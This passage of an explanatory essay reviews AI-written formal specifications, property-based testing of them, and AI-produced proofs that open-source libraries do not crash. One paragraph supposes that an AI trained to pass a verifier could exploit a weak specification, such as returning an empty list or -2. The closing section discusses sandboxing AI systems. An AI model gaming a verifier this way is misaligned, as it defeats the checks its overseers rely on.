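| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3 Codex specifications that accepted every valid case also accepted an invalid one. The setup may have contributed to this, because the three sample cases on which agents could test their drafts were all valid and so couldn't show that a specification was too weak.

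A simple search task illustrates such errors. The program receives a sorted list and must return the first position of a given number. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A postcondition that only requires the program to return the position of any 20 would also accept position 3. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the last would exclude this list because 20 repeats.

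Writing a specification also seems to be a different skill from programming. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, all with a single correct output per input. The same model solved 153 of them in Python, so it could often program a solution even when it had failed to specify what counts as one.

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test, so current scores are probably higher. But the problems were short and self-contained, with every requirement stated. Writing specifications for a large program with many files and an incomplete manual is likely to be harder.

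A second benchmark gave much lower scores, mostly for a different reason. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Rocq specifications for 164 short programming tasks. An AI prover then had to prove that each specification accepted the correct output in a large set of test cases. A specification failed if it provably accepted a wrong output. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the tasks.

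That figure is better than it looks, because even when experts wrote the specifications for the same 164 tasks, the best AI prover could complete the proofs for only 50 of them, or 30%. Most of the failures therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the proofs. Yang and colleagues warn that hard proofs can hide differences in the quality of specifications. Agarwal's team avoided much of this problem by running the specifications, so its scores are the better guide to quality.

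### Looking for counterexamples

Specifications often have faults, so a useful tool has to find them before anyone starts on a proof. Sergey's (2026) blog post with Yueyang Feng, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, compares two ways of doing this.

One way to check a specification is to prove small facts about it. Nik Swamy and Shuvendu Lahiri developed a version in which the verifier must show, without running any code, that any program meeting the specification would turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. If the specification also allows [1, 2, 3, 10], the proof fails. Each check takes milliseconds in languages such as Dafny, where automatic solvers handle most of the logic. Those solvers handle less of it in Lean, and the same budget allows only three or four checks there, compared with dozens in Dafny.

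The other way is property-based testing, in which a computer generates many cases and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Programmers have used it on ordinary code since 2000. To apply it to a specification, Sergey starts from an example consisting of an input i and its intended output o, and tries to refute three statements:

- pre(i): the precondition allows the input.
- post(i, o): the postcondition accepts the intended output.
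- For every other output o′, post(i, o′) is false.

The third statement exposes a specification that is too weak. Sergey's example is a sorting specification that an AI might write, which requires the output to be in ascending order and contain every element of the input. If it also counts repeats, it avoids both errors in the opening example, but it still allows extra elements. The test quickly finds that the specification accepts [0] as the output for an empty input.

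Random outputs rarely reveal flaws in a specification, because most are wrong in obvious ways. The method works better when it makes small changes to the right answer, such as adding one to a number or deleting an element. In one benchmark task, a program had to convert a number to binary and put "db" at each end, so that 0 becomes "db0db". The specification also accepted "db/db", because Lean turns negative results into zero when it subtracts natural numbers, so the slash counted as a 0. Changing one character of the correct answer can produce that string, which a random generator would almost never do.

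That task came from CLEVER, one of two published collections of Lean problems that the team checked. The team found that 18 of the 104 reference specifications in CLEVER were weak, as were 13 of the 188 in the other collection, VERINA. Other researchers used these specifications as the correct answers when grading AI. Both groups of maintainers acknowledged the faults, and VERINA's had fixed nearly all of theirs by May 2026.

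The test results can also guide repairs. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which splits a description into separate requirements and writes tests for each. Suppose the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. In [1, 2], both elements appear once, and the rule picks 1. If the draft specification also accepts 2, the system traces the failure to the rule for ties and rewrites only that clause. When a draft passes every test, a language model tries to invent new cases that break it.

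VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on VERINA's specification task with Claude Opus 4.5. It improved on simpler methods by up to 31.8 percentage points across the models Ye and colleagues tried. Splitting the description into requirements helped most. The correct outputs for the tests come from a reference program, which a language model writes if nobody supplies one. A model that misreads the task could then make the same mistake in both the program and the specification, and the specification would still pass the tests.

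*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) used property-based testing in a similar loop and reported 97.4% "semantic accuracy" on VERINA. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. Sergey's team also found that about 7% of VERINA's reference specifications were too weak, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little. Still, both results suggest that repeated testing and repair make AI much better at this task.

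Property-based testing has limits. The third statement assumes that each task has one correct output, but many have several. For example, a program that splits a list into small and large numbers may put each group in any order. The method also cannot detect when a specification describes one particular algorithm although the user cares only about the result. Passing every test does not prove that the specification is right.

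### What people still have to check

All these methods depend on examples, and someone has to decide whether the examples are right. Asking another AI would be quicker, but it can miss errors. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. A different model might do better, but a quarter is a high rate, because software proved to meet a wrong specification would contain the same errors.

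Human review is slow, and experts make mistakes too. Yang's team spent several person-weeks writing and cross-checking specifications for 164 short tasks. CLEVER and VERINA still contained faults after their makers had reviewed them.

Even professional cryptographers may get a specification wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, reported a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of ML-KEM in libcrux, a verified code library. Code proved to match that specification would compute the wrong function. The firm was in a bitter dispute with the library's developers, who had blocked its account, so its version of events is partisan. But anyone can check the constant against the published standard, and a tool like the Specification IDE should catch this kind of error.

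People may do better when they review examples instead of formulas. A user who cannot read Lean can still see that an empty list should not become [0]. Feng and colleagues suggest using the tested input-output pairs as a readable guide to the specification. Microsoft Research's *Trusted AI Assisted Programming* includes TiCoder, a tool that uses tests to clarify with the user what a program should do. This approach uses people's time well, provided the tool finds the few examples on which the specification and the user disagree.

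A specification for a large system may also describe a simplified model of the software, which can differ from the real system. In a keynote at PLDI, a programming languages conference, Kim (2026) recommended both trying to prove each proposed property and testing it on the real system, because a property can pass one check and fail the other.

### When the specification is as complex as the program

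Some programmers doubt that writing specifications is worth the effort. In an online discussion of *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025), a former practitioner objected that a specification is simpler than the code only for some problems. A file system is one example, because its code has to manage blocks, free space and the timing of disk access, while its specification can treat files as long arrays of bytes. This advantage shrinks as a program exposes more of its workings to its users.

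Some goals may have no formal version. Panchekha gives the example of a web page, which should be attractive, usable and accessible. Nobody knows how to formalize that overall goal. A designer still has to judge how to turn it into smaller decisions, such as giving the footer three columns of links, but a computer can then check whether the page follows them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* accepts that specifications, such as the formal description of the C programming language that a verified C compiler needs, can be very long and, like programs, can have bugs. The essay argues that proving the key parts of a system still greatly reduces errors, even if nobody can specify the rest.

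The reply is convincing for ordinary software. A proof that a program never reads outside its own memory is valuable even if it doesn't show that the program gives the right answers. Many programmers already write partial specifications in the form of property-based tests. For *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 11,039 of these tests from real Python projects and used AI to translate 2,772 of them into Lean. The translation is hard because the system has to describe Python's behaviour in Lean and work out which property each test was meant to check. ARIA funded the project, according to Galois' *FVSpec* page.

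Partial specifications offer less protection when an untrusted AI writes the program, as in Atlas's original design. A human programmer who knows the task is to sort a list will not normally return an empty one just because the specification allows it. An AI system trained to get its programs past a verifier might, if that were the easiest way to pass. Sergey gives a similar warning about a VERINA specification for finding the last position of a number in a list. The correct answer for a missing number was −1, but the specification accepted any negative integer, so a verifier would have certified a program that returned −2 instead.

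## Proving that real software meets its specification

Atlas Computing expected verified software to be useful first against hackers. It argued that AI would make software flaws easier to find and exploit, and that defenders' patches would often arrive too late. Proofs could remove whole classes of flaws without anyone having to find each one. Atlas forecast that AI could bring formal verification into wide use "in years not decades".

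### Why not just fix the bugs?

The claim about attackers has held up. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Atlas also worried that AI would add flaws, citing a 2022 study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. That study is too old to be strong evidence about current models.

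AI that finds flaws helps defenders too. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Other bugs may remain after these fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this use of formal methods but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

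Atlas's case therefore depends on timing. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as AI finds it, while a defender has to write a patch and wait for everyone to install it. To allow for this delay, Anthropic first publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details only after a disclosure window closes, according to its *About this dashboard*. This keeps attackers from learning about a flaw from Anthropic before then, but they may still find it with their own AI.

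A proof avoids this race because it also covers flaws that nobody has found. Suppose a program reads an image file whose first byte gives the length of the title, then copies the title into a space of 16 bytes. If the byte is 200, the program writes 184 bytes past the end, and an attacker may be able to use them to take control of the computer. A proof that the program never writes outside its own memory has to cover every value of that byte and every other place where the program writes to memory.

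### What verification used to cost

Atlas's examples were mostly small, critical pieces of software. One was seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Another was CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. CompCert dates from 2005 and was one of the first large successes of software verification, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). It is also useful to other verified projects because a faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a faulty program.

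Atlas's most dramatic example was HACMS, a DARPA programme that produced a verified system for an autonomous aircraft. A team of testers with physical access to the system tried to break in and failed. One of them said that if the technology were fully deployed, it might be hard even to imagine a way in. The proofs rule out the attacks that their specifications cover, but one team's failure does not show that no other attack exists.

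Atlas took these projects, along with verified cryptography, as evidence of demand for formal verification wherever reliability or efficiency justifies the cost. They also suggest that the cost was rarely justified, because a flaw in any of them would be unusually expensive.

The estimate that verified code costs about twice as much as unverified code is weak support for wider use of verification. Atlas does not name the project behind the estimate and cites only a recorded talk on YouTube. The ratio also depends on the price of the unverified version. If proofs add $400 to the cost of each line, they double the price of aircraft software that already costs $400 a line, but they multiply the price of a web application at $40 a line by 11. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes past verification more pessimistically, as taking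 years of expert effort and being impractical for most real projects.

### The October 2026 experiment

That post, published on 22 October 2026, describes the best test so far of whether AI has changed the cost. Anthropic ran the test with Theorem, the start-up that Jason Gross co-founded after his short time at Atlas. Gross is one of the post's 15 authors, and Atlas has no other visible connection to the test.

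The work started from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Each one has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to some part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned these tests into proofs. For the image program, the method would work like this:

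1. The team starts with an existing fuzz test, which already implies a rule: no input should crash the program.
2. It compiles the program for RISC-V, an open processor design, and restates the rule as a formal property of the compiled code.
3. Claude tries to write a proof. At the instruction that copies the title, it has to show that the length is never more than 16.
4. If the program never checks the length, Claude cannot show this. It can then try a length of 200, see the program fail and add the missing check.
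5. Claude writes a proof for the repaired program, and the core of Rocq checks every step.

The specification has the same form for every entry point:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, run(p, x) exits normally

Here p is the compiled program, and "run" refers to a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. A normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion. Assertions are checks that programmers build into their own code.

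Testing can't prove that software meets its specification, even for tiny inputs. An eight-byte input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 585,000 years. Fuzzing tools find many bugs by choosing inputs cleverly, but they try only a tiny share of the possible values.

In a few weeks, Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, more than 30 per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a billion lines for the same project, so the two sources may be counting different things. Either total is more than a person could reasonably read.

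A proof can fail because the program has a bug, because the program is correct but hard to reason about, or because Claude missed the argument. Anthropic also released specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove correct, so the 239 are the successes from a larger set.

The bugs are the best evidence for Atlas's claim that proofs can deal with flaws nobody knows about. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, all in libraries that had already been through Google's testing project. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, the same kind of error as the one in the image program.

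Andrews and Zhang (2026) had a similar experience in a separate project. In *Formalizing CPython*, they used Claude Opus 5.5 to study CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The model translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and the translations had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about them. By 9 November 2026, a second AI agent had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reports describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

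One of the functions copied into Lean calculates how many numbers are in a range. For a range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4. The C code does this with numbers that wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, and the Lean copy has to wrap the same way. A copy that used ordinary whole numbers would be easier to reason about but could hide a bug.

Andrews and Zhang proved facts about Lean copies, so a proof might not apply to the real program if their tests missed a difference between the two. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this by working on the compiled code. They did not have to trust the compiler or rewrite the libraries in another language, but they had to trust their model of the machine.

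### What the proofs leave out

"Does not crash" is an unusually easy property to specify. It is the same for every program, and the fuzz tests already included it, so the team avoided most of the work of deciding what each library should do. An image library that displayed every picture upside down would still meet this specification. The proofs also cover only code reachable from an entry point, and a large library may have many functions that no fuzz test calls.

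Anthropic went further with two other programs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. This is a much stronger guarantee than the absence of crashes, but it depended on a detailed standard that already existed.

Python has no such standard. For the second program, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and used Verus to prove that it followed a formal specification of CPython's behavior. Because the specification could be wrong, the new interpreter and CPython also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. Their results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all on known edge cases. This comparison tested the specification as much as the interpreter, and it was possible only because a working version of Python already existed.

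The 239 crash proofs also depend on a simplified model of a machine. In the model, each program has a fixed amount of memory and runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time. All its code is in one file, while many real programs load shared libraries when they start. The model also assumes that the hardware works correctly. The proofs therefore don't cover failures caused by two threads changing the same data at once or by a faulty memory chip.

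Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, and a library compiled for x86 is a different program from the one that Claude verified. Eight days after Anthropic's post, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, including the standard C library. Zellic, a security firm, produced the proof using AI models and expert guidance. x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V, and this first result concerns only one program, but the result suggests that the restriction to RISC-V is temporary.

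The limit to single threads may be temporary as well. Researchers recently took 102 days to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system that runs on several processor cores at once. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of RISC-V that their proof relied on. An error in a processor model like this one can undermine every proof that uses it.

Verification doesn't remove the delay in patching existing software. Where Claude had to repair a library, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so users of the old version are still exposed until the maintainers accept the fix and the users install it. Any later change to the code requires a new proof, and a new version of the compiler may require one too. Atlas's argument works best for software that developers verify before release and keep verifying afterwards.

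### How the forecast has fared

Atlas's document describes testimony from January 2024 as recent, so the forecast of "years not decades" was less than three years old when Anthropic and Theorem published their results. The forecast now looks right for proofs that existing libraries do not crash.

It is less clear whether the proofs are affordable. The work took a few weeks, but that is little guide to its price, and most maintainers of open-source libraries are volunteers without access to an AI company's computing budget. A developer would also have to pay again whenever the code changed. Keles argues that AI has already made formal verification mainstream, citing the number of new start-ups and the interest of leading programmers. But he also writes that he doesn't gain much confidence in a system from hearing that someone has formally verified it, because people use the phrase to mean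 very different things.

Atlas was wrong, or at least early, about how the change would come. It wanted researchers to develop new kinds of AI that produce verified output instead of making language models more capable, and it hoped that easier verification would draw effort away from risky general-purpose systems. In the October experiment, verification became easier because general-purpose language models like Claude had become more capable, which is nearly the opposite of what Atlas had hoped for.

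Google DeepMind has a more specialised system, AlphaProof Code, which writes large proofs about compiled code, including cryptographic software, and a proof checker then verifies them, according to TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a podcast. A proof excludes only the bugs that violate its specification, so TWiT overstates the result when it describes software that people can verify to be free of bugs.

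Harmonic, a start-up co-founded by Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the trading company Robinhood, built its Aristotle system for mathematics. It has since extended Aristotle to software and chip design, as KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports. Engineers have used Aristotle and another AI prover on cryptographic code for an Ethereum Foundation project. They first translated the code from Rust into Lean, so the proofs rely on the translation being accurate.

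### Atlas's remaining part

Atlas now contributes to this field mainly through Alexandre Rademaker's two projects. CSLib gives people who write specifications in Lean a shared set of computer science definitions. Without one, each team has to define basic concepts itself and may get them wrong.

The start-up &Truth is building its verification tools on Lean and open-source projects including CSLib, according to John Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*. It also plans to open-source its own basic libraries. This is a good sign for CSLib, although &Truth had only just announced itself and its tools are unproven.

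Rademaker's other project, on the Amazon Web Services library for very large numbers, suits formal verification well. Cryptography uses numbers that are too big for a processor to handle in one step, so a program splits them into 64-bit pieces and carries from one piece to the next, as people do with digits on paper. The code can be intricate because it has to be fast, but the specification for addition is simple:

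value(output) = value(a) + value(b)

Here "value" turns the pieces back into an ordinary number. Suppose the code loses a carry that should pass through a middle piece. The error appears only when the two pieces being added sum to exactly 2⁶⁴ − 1 and a carry arrives from the piece before. With random inputs, the chance of this is below one in 10¹⁹, so ordinary random testing would almost certainly miss the error, while a proof would have to cover this case. The project had only just begun when Miyazono announced it in February 2026, and he reported no results.

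### A verified program and the AI that wrote it

None of these proofs is about the AI that wrote it. Rocq accepted Claude's proofs because every step was valid, and it would accept the same proofs from a model with harmful goals. So the 239 proofs give almost no evidence of how Claude would behave if asked to manage a company's email.

Verifying Claude itself would require a formal specification of acceptable behaviour for every request it might receive, and a proof that a neural network far larger than any of these programs meets it. Proving that the software does not crash would help little, because a model can give dangerous advice while the software that runs it works perfectly.

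Verified software can still limit what an AI system is able to do. If an AI runs inside a verified sandbox, an environment that restricts its access to the rest of the computer, a proof could show that no program it writes can read files outside the sandbox. But the sandbox would have to let some information out for the AI to be useful, and the proof would not cover what a person does after reading that information.
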